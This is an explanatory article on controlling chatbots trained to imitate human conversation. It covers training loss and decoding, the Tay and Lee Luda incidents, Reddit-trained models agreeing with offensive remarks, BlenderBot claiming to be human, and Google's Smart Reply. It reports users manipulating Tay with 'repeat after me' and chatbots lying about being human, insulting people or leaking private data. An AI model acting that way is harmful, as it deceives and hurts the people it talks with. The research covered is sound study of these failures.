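# Controllability of neural dialogue systems trained by imitation of human conversation

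## How a dialogue system learns by imitating people

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. A neural dialogue system does this with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers run the network over examples and adjust the parameters until its outputs fit them. From 2015 onward, a line of research took its examples from recorded human conversation, and engineers tuned the network to give high probability to the replies that people had actually given. This method, called imitation training, produced fluent chatbots with very few hand-designed components. However, the finished network reproduces what people tend to say whether or not its designers want it said, a problem that was mostly absent from older systems. Controlling such a system means being able to prevent, require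 or change particular outputs once the system is in use, and knowing how reliably this can be done.

### From rules to a single network

Commercial dialogue systems kept the same basic design for about three decades. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021), a doctoral thesis on controlling conversational networks, describes this design as four components that run in sequence. When a bank customer types that she needs to check her balance, the understanding component turns the sentence into a form that lists the subject as banking, the request as balance and the account as unknown. The state tracker merges this form with what she typed earlier. The dialogue manager applies its rules to the merged form and, because the account is still missing, chooses to ask for it. The text generator turns that action into a sentence, traditionally by filling in a template.

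Because people write those rules and templates by hand, they can also change them directly. If the bank's lawyers want a warning before every balance, a programmer adds a line and the warning appears every time. But hand-written patterns rarely carry over to conversations that their writers did not foresee. This is a serious limitation in open-ended chat, though it matters little at a bank.

An end-to-end system replaces all four components with one network. The network takes in the conversation so far and produces a reply, with no step in between where a programmer could add the lawyers' warning. What determines the reply is spread across the network's parameters, which is why Madotto calls the style and topics of such systems "hard to surgically change". Programmers add a new subject to a rule-based system by writing more rules, and to an end-to-end system by retraining the whole network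 on the old and new subjects together. In 2021, Madotto wrote that assistants such as Alexa and Siri were moving slowly towards end-to-end designs, and that the lack of explicit control was one of the main obstacles.

### The training objective

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the conversation so far, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed with the earlier tokens already in place. Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum, taken over every token of every recorded reply, as small as possible:

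L = Σ −log p(next token | conversation so far)

A token that the network gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the network gave the three tokens of a recorded reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The whole reply had probability 0.01, and it adds 0.693 + 1.609 + 2.303 = 4.605 to the sum. A small change to the parameters that raises any of the three probabilities lowers the sum, and training consists of a very long series of such changes.

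The training objective is a sum with no term for courtesy, truth or the interests of the company that runs the system. Designers can express such preferences only by choosing the training conversations. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, the Google paper that opened this line of research, Vinyals and Le (2015) conceded that they were "optimizing the wrong objective function", because people converse for longer-term purposes, such as exchanging information, which predicting the next step does not capture.

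A made-up case shows what the objective does with unwelcome material. Let the training data contain 100 human replies to the same message, 16 of them abusive, and let q be the total probability that the network gives to the abusive ones. The part of the average loss that depends on q is

−0.16 log q − 0.84 log(1 − q)

and it reaches its minimum at exactly q = 0.16. A network that almost never produced abuse, with q = 0.01, would score 0.745 here, against 0.440 for the network that matches the data. Training therefore pushes the well-behaved network back towards 16%, and of 1,000 replies drawn from the best-fitting one, about 160 will be abusive. Real data seldom contain the same message a hundred times, so in practice the network pools evidence from similar conversations and the 16% describes a kind of exchange. Deleting the abusive replies would move the minimum to zero for this message.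 How the network then responds to messages that resemble nothing in the data is a separate matter, and the sum does not settle it.

### From probabilities to a reply

The network produces probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into text. Engineers can change the decoding without changing the network, so *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) compares several search methods on one fixed type of network. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial replies, such as ten, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the ten most probable results. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, sometimes from only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling).

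Sampling usually comes with a setting named temperature, T. If the network's raw score for token i is z_i, the probability used in the draw is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At temperature T = 1, the network's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens, and higher temperatures give unlikely ones a better chance. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, compares replies from two decoding methods to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Beam search produced ten slight variations on two replies, one of which was "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The replies produced by sampling included a short autobiography that mentioned snorkeling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology.

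Decoding also changes how often abuse appears in the made-up case, and the direction of the change depends on how the replies are worded. If the 84 acceptable replies all differ while the 16 abusive ones are the same insult, the insult is the most probable reply, at 16% against 1% for each of the others, and a search for the most probable reply always returns it. If the 84 acceptable replies are identical, the same search never returns abuse. Lowering the temperature T has a less extreme effect. When the choice between an insult and a civil reply depends on which of two tokens comes next, setting T to 0.5 cuts the rate of abuse from 16% to about 3.5%, but it also makes everything else the system produces more predictable.

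Some decoding rules hold without exception. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) was the first description of Facebook's BlenderBot. It reports blocking the token that ends a reply until the reply had reached 20 tokens. Human judges who read conversations between copies of the model found the version with the longer replies more engaging, by 83% to 17%. The rule works because a program can count tokens, but there is no comparable count for abuse.

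Engineers measure how well a network predicts held-out conversations by its perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, and a perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction. Values are comparable only between networks that share a vocabulary. Adiwardana and colleagues had crowd workers chat freely with versions of Meena and mark whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Versions with lower perplexity scored higher, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the scores. This was a strong argument for pursuing imitation further, although perplexity also falls when a network predicts people's insults more accurately.

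### Four models, 2015 to 2020

Vinyals and Le trained two networks. One learned from 30 million tokens of chats between an IT helpdesk and its customers, and could guide a user through a password problem. The other learned from 62 million sentences of film subtitles, on the rough assumption that consecutive lines came from different characters. Perplexity was 8 on the helpdesk data and 17 on the subtitles, compared with 18 and 28 for older models that predict from counts of short word sequences.

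Four years later, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* project (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) further trained GPT-2, OpenAI's general text-predicting network, on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit, 1.8 billion words in all. The largest version had 762 million parameters. When judges compared pairs of single replies for relevance, they preferred the 345-million-parameter version's reply 45% of the time and the human reply 47% of the time. Microsoft published the network but withheld the decoding code "owing to occasional toxic outputs".

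Meena and BlenderBot followed within a few months of each other in 2020. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversation, arranged as 867 million pairs of context and reply. BlenderBot came in three sizes, up to 9.4 billion parameters. The two larger models learned first from 1.5 billion Reddit comments, and all three then learned from much smaller sets of conversations that paid workers had written to display personality, knowledge and empathy. The workers had instructions to avoid toxic language. The designers now had quite specific aims for how the system should talk, but they still conveyed them through the training data.

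### What designers may want from control

For a designer, controlling such a network can mean preventing an output, requiring one, changing the system's behaviour after release, or stating how often it fails. Achieving one of these goals does not ensure the others.

Strictly, preventing an output means making it impossible. A system that uses only templates cannot produce a sentence that nobody wrote. The temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling every possible reply has some chance of appearing, however small. Top-k sampling excludes all but the k most probable tokens, but in some conversations the tokens that form an insult are among those kept.

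Requiring a particular output is a different problem, and the network that Vinyals and Le trained on film subtitles failed at a very easy version of it, giving the same occupation twice. It said it was a lawyer when asked about its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Either answer is likely from a film character. The network had no single place where a designer could set its occupation, as a rule-based system would.

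Changing the network after release means retraining it, and training Meena took 30 days on 2,048 processor cores. Designers who need a change sooner have to leave the network as it is and add something that acts on its inputs or outputs.

Designers have to sample replies and count the failures to estimate the failure rate, because perplexity is only an average over all tokens. If a team samples 3,000 replies and finds none abusive, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of abusive replies is below about one in 1,000. At a million replies a day, the system could still produce nearly 1,000 abusive ones. The conclusion also applies only to messages like those in the test. Real users write their own messages, and adversarial users, who deliberately try to make the system say something unacceptable, will look for ones the test left out.

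### Imitation in 2025 and 2026

Developers of most current chatbots still start with imitation, training a base model to predict text of every kind, including recorded conversation. They then change its behaviour with further stages such as preference training, which moves it towards replies that people rate as better. Imitation remains the main objective in some specialised systems. The clearest example is the user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test or train an assistant without recruiting people.

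*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants instructed to simulate users do it badly. They state their wishes too clearly, accept diversions too readily and hardly ever end the conversation. The team instead trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to predict the person's turns, given a short summary of what the person wanted. On a separate collection of conversations, the resulting model, UserLM-8b, reached a perplexity of 7.42, against 36.29 for an assistant model of the same size. GPT-4o, working as the assistant on programming and arithmetic tasks, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

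The designers want the model to reproduce human habits for this purpose, but they still had to add controls. Unfiltered samples were not good enough for the task experiments, so Naous and colleagues prevented turns from starting with "I", "You" or "Here", blocked the token that ends the conversation, and discarded any turn longer than 25 words, shorter than three, or repeated verbatim. They attribute the need for these rules to the model's small size and expect larger models to do without them, but they did not test this. They also warn that UserLM-8b may be more prone to toxic language than an assistant, since its base model had probably not gone through the usual safety training.

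Papers from 2026 disagree about how much a simulator can learn from imitation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) favours base models, arguing that assistant training moves a model's output away from the distribution of human dialogue and that base models better capture the variety of human speakers. *HumanLM* (2026) argues that simulators trained by imitation mostly copy surface patterns and style. It therefore has the model also write out the beliefs and emotions behind a reply, and rewards descriptions that agree with what the real person went on to say. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator for being hard to tell from the real person, and reports that this suits the task better than rewarding a match with the recorded reply. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) explicitly aims for control, and gives the simulator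 a target intent for its next turn. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) keeps human conversations as training data and adds supervised reasoning and 13 patterns of user behaviour. Agents trained against its 9-billion-parameter simulator later did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained against GPT-5.5.

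## What imitation copies: Tay, Lee Luda and models trained on Reddit

A company that offers a chatbot to the public wants it to copy only some human habits, whereas a user simulator is meant to copy them all. Recorded conversations contain both the wanted and the unwanted habits. This problem became widely known when Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 and the South Korean company Scatter Lab had to withdraw Lee Luda in 2021. Researchers then measured similar problems in models whose design and training data were public.

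### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the bot was a joint project of the company's research arm and its Bing search engine unit. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch, by which time it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist. Peter Lee, the head of research, published an apology on 25 March. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but did not specify the vulnerability. He wrote that the bot would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

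Many of Tay's offensive tweets were copies of text that users had sent it after the words "repeat after me". Copying on request requires no learning, and if programmers had built it in as a feature, they could have removed it just as easily. Microsoft has never made clear whether the behavior was built in or learned.

Tay also wrote tweets that no user had dictated. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described a bot that began by parroting users and ended by generating racially charged remarks of its own. Microsoft had meant Tay to learn from the people it talked to. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But Microsoft did not explain how the learning worked. Users'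 messages may have changed the model's parameters within hours, been added to a stock of possible replies, or only influenced the conversation in which they appeared. The Holocaust answer might have come from that day's users or from text that Microsoft had collected beforehand. The usual account, that Tay began as a blank slate and Twitter users taught it to be racist in less than a day, is plausible for some of the tweets but unproven for any particular one.

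Tay's designers did build in some control by writing canned replies for certain subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014. These seem to have worked where they applied, but attackers could use any other subject. A fixed reply also caused trouble on 30 March, when Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and the bot got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Because the tweets mentioned Tay's own username, they reached its more than 200,000 followers.

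Tay showed that people will organise to make a bot say vile things in public, because they find the result funny and no person on the other end gets hurt or walks away. They seldom do this to a human stranger, so the human conversations a bot learns from contain few good examples of how to respond to such hostility. Some of Lee Luda's users traded tips for drawing the bot into sexual talk, and people also abused Meta's BlenderBot 3 when the company opened it to the public in 2022.

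### Lee Luda

Much more is publicly known about the data behind Lee Luda, because a regulator investigated it. Scatter Lab released the chatbot on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted about 750,000 users in roughly three weeks. The company suspended it in January 2021, after users published replies that expressed disgust at lesbians and contempt for disabled people, and others noticed what looked like real names and addresses in its messages.

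Lee Luda's training data came from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. Customers had uploaded their private conversations to two Scatter Lab apps, Science of Love and TextAt, which analysed couples' relationships from their chat history. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 customers to develop Lee Luda, without removing or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The company had also built a database of about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties, and the model answered each message by picking one of them as its reply.

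Lee Luda was therefore a retrieval system, whose network ranked existing sentences and did not compose new ones. In principle, this gives designers the strictest kind of prevention, since a sentence they delete from the database can never appear again. But the database was far too large for anyone to read. Checking one sentence a second, day and night, would take more than three years. Even a full check would not have prevented every offensive reply, because a harmless sentence such as "yes, I think so too" becomes offensive in reply to a slur.

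In April 2021 the Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000. Scatter Lab had told customers of its apps that their data might help to develop new services, but the Commission held that this was not consent to building a chatbot from their private messages. The Commission decided the case under privacy law and did not rule on whether a company may let a chatbot insult minorities.

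Scatter Lab relaunched Lee Luda in 2022 with pseudonymised training data, a system for detecting abusive messages, and a generative model that composed replies instead of selecting them from a fixed list. The relaunched bot no longer sent customers' own sentences to strangers. But Scatter Lab could also no longer rule out a reply by deleting it from the list, so it relied more on the detection system.

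### Agreement with offensive remarks

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied replies that become offensive because of what they answer. They collected 2,000 discussion threads from May to October 2019 on Reddit, which had also supplied training data for DialoGPT and BlenderBot. Half came from Reddit as a whole and half from communities with a record of toxic posts. In each half, 500 threads were chosen at random, and the other 500 ended in a comment that a classifier had rated as probably offensive.

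The team added two replies to each thread, one from the 345-million-parameter DialoGPT and one from GPT-3, OpenAI's general text-predicting network with 175 billion parameters. They gave GPT-3 the thread with an introduction describing it as a conversation between people on Reddit. Five crowd workers then judged every comment and reply. They labelled each one offensive if it was toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, intentionally or not, and marked whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment. A label of "offensive" or "agrees" counted if at least two of the five workers chose it.

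Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, so the pattern carried over to them in a weaker form. Baheti and colleagues also ran their classifiers over 5 million threads from the same six months and found that users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones.

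The direction of this result is more certain than the exact percentages. The team over-sampled toxic communities, so the 42% figure does not apply to Reddit as a whole. The workers also often differed over what counts as agreement, and their consistency score was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, their combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator in a check of 40 threads.

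Baheti and colleagues suspect the cause is that readers who find a comment repulsive usually scroll past it, while readers who like it reply. If so, the training data could show agreement as a common response to such comments even if many Reddit users dislike them, because people who don't reply don't appear in the data. No designer at Microsoft or Facebook, and no individual Reddit user, chose this behavior. It arises from the way the data accumulate, and a designer who read a few hundred threads looking for bad comments could easily miss it.

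Microsoft filtered out threads containing offensive phrases before training DialoGPT, which reduced the model's swearing but did not stop it from giving offensive replies. The workers judged 179 of its 2,000 replies (9%) offensive, compared with 389 (19%) for GPT-3. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained a term from a list of 378 profane words and patterns, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of those by Reddit users. Most of the offensive replies were direct insults, which do not require profanity, and others were offensive because they agreed with an earlier remark.

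### Changing one behaviour without disturbing others

The same team then tried to correct DialoGPT. They used their classifiers to label replies in the 5 million threads as safe or offensive, and as agreeing or neutral, and drew samples of about 250,000 threads for each experiment. In one method, they trained DialoGPT further on only the desired kind of reply. In the other, they trained it on all kinds, with a control token in front of each reply to mark its type, and then supplied the "safe" or "neutral" token when the model generated replies. They tested the methods on 500 new threads that ended in an offensive comment.

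According to the classifiers, further training on safe replies reduced offensive replies from 29.6% to 16.0% but raised agreement with the offensive comment from 13.8% to 18.4%. The training objective rewards any resemblance to the chosen replies, including traits that nobody had in mind when choosing them. When the team trained on replies that were both safe and neutral, agreement fell to 9.0%, with offensive replies at 18.2%. To do this, the team had to know that agreement was a separate problem and have labels for it.

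To check the classifiers' results, Baheti and colleagues also had people judge replies from four of the systems on 250 of the threads. A reply counted as plausible if it made sense in the conversation. The comparison suggested that the stance classifier had missed some of the agreement.

| System | Plausible | Agrees with the offensive comment | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 21.2% | 26.0% |
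| BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters) | 91.2% | 26.0% | 13.6% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe and neutral replies | 77.2% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT with "safe" and "neutral" control tokens | 84.0% | 21.6% | 22.8% |

BlenderBot had the fewest offensive replies and the most agreement. Its last stage of training used polite conversations between crowd workers, and it often opened with phrases such as "I know right?". Polite strangers often agree warmly with each other, so a model trained on their conversations will probably agree warmly with a bigot as well. Retraining DialoGPT brought modest gains. Agreement fell from 21.2% to 17.2%, a difference of ten replies out of 250, which could be chance. The control tokens made hardly any difference to agreement.

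The team had no rules to edit, so it could only change the examples, and each new set changed several behaviours at once. Human judges did not assess the version trained only on safe replies, so the evidence that it agreed more often comes only from the classifier. BlenderBot's scores support the same conclusion, although BlenderBot also differs from DialoGPT in size and many other ways.

### Claims to be human

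Some inoffensive sentences, most obviously a claim to be human, are true when a person writes them but false when a machine copies them. For *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) collected more than 2,500 ways of asking whether one is talking to a machine. They put 100 of these to the 1.4-billion-parameter BlenderBot, each as the first message of a conversation. BlenderBot claimed to be human in 70 cases and confirmed that it was a machine in eight.

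The training objective makes this result close to inevitable. In recorded conversations, people asked whether they are human say yes, so a network has a lower loss if it gives that answer a high probability than if it favours saying that it is a chatbot. Filtering the data for abuse would not remove these answers, because they are inoffensive and true of the people who gave them. Gros and colleagues tested BlenderBot with its filter for offensive output switched on, but that filter does not catch polite lies.

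BlenderBot's designers had provided a way to influence such answers through a persona, a few sentences of self-description placed before the conversation. By default, the model received two such sentences at random. Gros and colleagues replaced these with statements that the speaker was a chatbot, was made by example.com, and had the purpose of helping people. Confirmations rose from eight to 43. In 28 cases the model still claimed to be human, and in another 25 it contradicted itself within a single reply, for instance by opening with "Yes, I am human" and then describing itself as a chatbot. In one reply it named Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, as its creator.

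The persona sentences change the probabilities of the next tokens, as any other text in the conversation would. They influence the answer but do not determine it, because it also depends on everything the network has learned about how people answer this question. The test was also favourable, since the question came immediately after the persona. Gros and colleagues expected fewer confirmations later in a conversation but did not measure this.

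Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, which their makers had assembled from separate components, mostly failed on the same 100 questions because they did not understand them, whereas BlenderBot produced a fluent and relevant answer that was false. Google Assistant confirmed that it was a machine 35 times and never claimed to be human. Alexa confirmed it 15 times, and 62 times it either did not know or declined to answer. It denied being a machine twice, in garbled replies where it seemed to have mistaken part of the question for a name. The 100 phrasings included many rare ones, so these figures do not show how often ordinary users would get a straight answer.

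In a survey with 96 ratings of each reply, users found the truthful "I am a chatbot" most appropriate, scoring it 6.3 out of 7, against 2.9 for "I am human" and 2.6 for "Sorry, I don't know". Rather than rely on the network for the truthful answer, a designer can get it more dependably by training a separate classifier to recognise the question and sending a canned reply whenever it does. The best such classifier in the study caught about 94% of the questions from a new group of crowd workers, and the rest would still have gone through to the network.

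### Errors in long conversations

Both studies tested a single reply in each conversation. A deployed system writes many replies, and each becomes part of the text the network uses to predict the next one. People wrote all the earlier turns in the training data, but a deployed system has written about half of them itself, and any mistakes it made remain in the text.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed what this feedback can cost, using programs that learned to play video games from recordings of a skilled player. Suppose that a learner imitates an expert for T steps, and that a wrong step costs at most 1. Let ε be the learner's probability of departing from the expert's choice in the situations that the expert gets into. The learner's expected total cost J then satisfies

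J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can lead to many more. The chance of making a first mistake within T steps is at most εT. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this mistake can take the learner into situations quite unlike any in the recordings, where it has no reason to do well. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes. Multiplying εT by T gives the bound, and they note that in some problems the number of mistakes does grow this fast.

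A chatbot might give one bad reply in 1,000 when people wrote all of the conversation so far. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, it will average 0.02 bad replies in a 20-reply conversation and 0.1 in a 100-reply conversation. If it never recovers, every reply after the first bad one is also bad, and the averages rise to about 0.21 and 4.9. The longer conversation then has about 23 times as many bad replies, though it is only five times as long. A test that asks the chatbot to add one reply to a human conversation would find the same error rate, one in 1,000, in both cases.

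Real chatbots fall between these extremes. A user who notices a contradiction can point it out and bring the conversation back. But hostile text in a conversation, including the chatbot's own replies, makes further hostility more likely. The crowd workers found 9% of DialoGPT's replies offensive across the 2,000 Reddit threads, and the later judges found 26% offensive where the last comment was itself offensive. The judges and threads differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is wide.

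Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these corrections along with the original recordings. With DAgger, the excess error grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. For a chatbot, people would have to read conversations that the system had already derailed and write better replies at those points, because recorded human conversations do not contain such corrections, however many are collected.

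Fourteen years later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can do much better than the εT² bound suggests. ("Behavior cloning" is the usual name for imitation from recordings in robotics.) The older analysis counts errors one step at a time. But the loss used to train chatbots, summed over all the tokens of a conversation, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Minimising it fits whole sequences, and this allowed Foster and colleagues to bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere at all. Take n recorded sequences, a set of |Π| candidate models that includes the expert, and an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability 1 − δ, the learner falls short of the expert's expected score by at most

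8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the highest score that a whole sequence can earn. The length T does not appear. If only the outcome of a conversation counts, such as whether the customer's password works at the end, R stays fixed and longer conversations need no more recordings than short ones. If every reply earns its own score, R grows with T and the shortfall grows in proportion to length instead of its square.

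The result requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as chatbots do. The other conditions are harder to meet. People do not always give the same reply to the same message. Foster and colleagues proved that for an expert whose behaviour varies in this way, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the conversation's length if each reply is scored separately. If only the outcome is scored, the guarantee remains independent of length, but the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of recordings.

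The condition that the expert be among the candidate models is the most doubtful for conversation, because a chatbot cannot be built to the same design as the people on Reddit it imitates. Foster and colleagues satisfied the condition in their experiments by having one neural network imitate another of the same design. Imitators of a simulated walker and of a player of the Atari game Beam Rider did no worse over longer runs. Performance did decline with length in a small language task, closing brackets in the correct order, which the team attributed to the more complex network that longer strings require.

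In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied training when no candidate model matches the data exactly. They measured a model's error as the squared distance between its distribution over whole sequences and the true one. Even if the best candidate's error is at most ε², training on next-token prediction can select a model whose error is of the order of ε² times the number of tokens in a sequence, up to a fixed ceiling. More data do not help, because the error comes from the objective. They proved that every objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. Other methods avoid it in principle, but under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can do very much better, even for a simple class of models.

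These are worst-case results, and they do not predict how quickly any particular chatbot will deteriorate. Ross and Bagnell's analysis gives designers a reason to test the fiftieth reply separately from the first, in conversations where the system wrote its own side. The later work implies that length alone is not necessarily harmful, and that a model may still perform well in long exchanges if it is large enough to represent its data well and is trained on many complete conversations.

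Even then, these guarantees measure the learner against the people in the recordings, whatever those people were like. A perfect imitator of the Reddit users in *Just Say No* would have no shortfall, yet it would agree with 42% of offensive comments from its first reply to its hundredth. The mathematics also assumes that a chatbot's users will respond as the people in the recordings did. But those people were talking to other people, and Tay's users knew that they were talking to a bot.

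## Allowing only certain replies: Google's Smart Reply and constrained decoding

Designers who want a guarantee about what a system will say can decide in advance which replies are acceptable and let the network choose only among those. Lee Luda's database was such a list, though far too long for anyone to check. Five years earlier, Google had built a more careful version for Smart Reply, a feature of its Inbox email app. From November 2015, the app suggested up to three short replies to a message, and the user could send any of them with one tap.

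Constrained generation means producing text under a rule that makes some outputs impossible. The strictest form is choosing a reply from a list. Looser rules let the network write new sentences as long as they follow a plan or a grammar. A program can enforce either kind of rule without exception, but only for properties it can check, and the method of enforcement can make the permitted replies worse.

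### How Google built the list

Google's Smart Reply used the same kind of network as Vinyals and Le's chatbots, trained on emails and people's replies to them. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) explains why the team did not simply show users the replies that the network rated most probable. A common reply could be ungrammatical ("your the best!"), too familiar ("thanks hon!") or rude ("Leave me alone"). Blocking listed words would remove profanity and misspellings but not "Leave me alone", because each of its words is harmless on its own.

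The team started with the few million most common sentences in people's replies. Software reduced each one to its grammatical core, so that "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" counted as versions of the same reply. The team then defined about 100 groups by purpose, such as thanking someone, and gave each group three to five example sentences. A program linked sentences that shared words or short phrases and spread the group labels along these links from the examples to similar sentences. It then sampled 100 unlabeled sentences, treated each as a possible new group, and repeated the process until no more groups appeared. This produced up to five times as many groups as the team had defined.

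Finally, human raters judged whether the highest-scoring sentences in each group fit the group's meaning. A curt refusal does fit a group of refusals, so the tone of the list depended largely on which groups the team accepted and on how polite the most common email sentences were.

For privacy reasons, Google's engineers could not read the emails and saw only statistics on anonymised sentences that many users had written. This made debugging harder, but it also meant the list was unlikely to include a sentence about one user's private life, like those Lee Luda repeated to strangers.

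### Searching the list with a prefix tree

Scoring every sentence on the list against every incoming email would have taken too long for a service that processed hundreds of millions of messages a day. The team therefore stored the list as a prefix tree, in which sentences with the same opening words share a branch. If the list contained only "Yes, I can", "Yes, I will" and "Sorry, I can't", the network would have to start with "Yes" or "Sorry". After "Yes, I", it could continue only with "can" or "will". Because the network can only follow the tree's branches, every reply it completes is on the list.

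Smart Reply ran a beam search on this tree. The computation grows with the number of partial replies kept and the length of the reply, but not with the number of sentences on the list. In 93% of cases, a search that kept 16 partial replies found the same best reply as scoring the whole list, and keeping 128 raised this to 99%. The search misses the best reply when it discards that reply early because of an improbable opening. It then suggests a less suitable reply, but still one from the list.

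Kannan and colleagues also tested the ranking on emails where the person's real reply was on the list. The network placed that reply in its top ten 48% of the time, compared with 32% for a method that ignored the email and ranked the most common sentences first.

### The "I love you" problem

An early prototype of Smart Reply tended to suggest "I love you" in reply to almost any email. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) traces this to the training objective. The network was trained to imitate human replies, and "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so it gave them high probability whenever its predictions were uncertain.

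The team corrected this tendency by dividing a reply's probability by a measure of how common the reply is in general. Google described the calculation only in outline, but made-up numbers can illustrate it. Suppose that, after an email about a budget meeting, the network gives "I love you" a probability of 0.02 and "I'll bring the figures" a probability of 0.005. "I love you" ranks first by probability alone. If the probabilities across all emails are 0.03 and 0.0002, the ratios are about 0.7 and 25, so "I'll bring the figures" ranks first instead. The product team's shorter announcement, *Computer, respond to this email*, credits the correction to feedback from employees, who had often seen "I love you" suggested at work.

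Smart Reply's list of permitted sentences could not have solved this problem by itself. Kannan and colleagues give "i love you" as an example of the groups the team defined by hand, so they apparently considered it an acceptable reply to some emails. The correction made it less likely to appear when nothing in the email called for it. The list guarantees only that each suggestion comes from it. As with Lee Luda's database, a harmless sentence can still be wrong for its context, such as "Sounds good!" in reply to news of a death.

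### When to suggest a reply, and which three

Google reduced bad matches by often suggesting nothing. A separate, smaller network called the triggering model examined each email first, and only about 11% of emails got suggestions. The model used the words of the email and facts such as whether the sender was in the recipient's address book and whether the recipient had answered that person before. It was trained on emails that people had answered from a phone and emails they had not answered. Given one of each, it scored the answered email higher about 85% of the time.

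The triggering model was also supposed to withhold suggestions on sensitive topics. But people answer news of a death from their phones, so whether an email got a reply is a poor guide to whether it is sensitive.

For the emails that passed, the highest-ranked replies were often variations on one answer, such as "I'll be there" and "I will be there". Smart Reply therefore never showed two replies from the same group. The network also strongly favored positive replies. The team thought this was because people may agree by email more often than they refuse, and may word refusals less directly. To give users a real choice, if at least one of the top two suggestions was a yes and none of the three was a no, the program ran a second search among the refusals on the list and put the best one in third place. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there",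 "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

This is a rare case in which designers successfully required a particular kind of output from an imitation-trained network. They could do it because every sentence on the list was already labeled by purpose. Users seem to have valued the variety, since clicks on suggestions fell by about 7.5% when the team switched off the diversity rules.

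Smart Reply helped write 10% of the replies Inbox users sent from mobile devices. It produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day, and users sent 4,115 of them. Google kept the fixed list in the faster version that *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes. In May 2017, Google extended the feature from Inbox to the main Gmail app, as The Kurzweil Library's *Google rolls out new ‘smart reply’ machine-learning email software* (2017) reported.

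Two features of email made this much control possible. A person read every suggestion before sending it, so the user could dismiss most bad suggestions at a glance. The system could also offer no suggestions for 89% of messages. A chatbot sends its replies without anyone approving them, and it has to answer nearly every message, even if only with a scripted line.

### Following a plan in task-oriented dialogue

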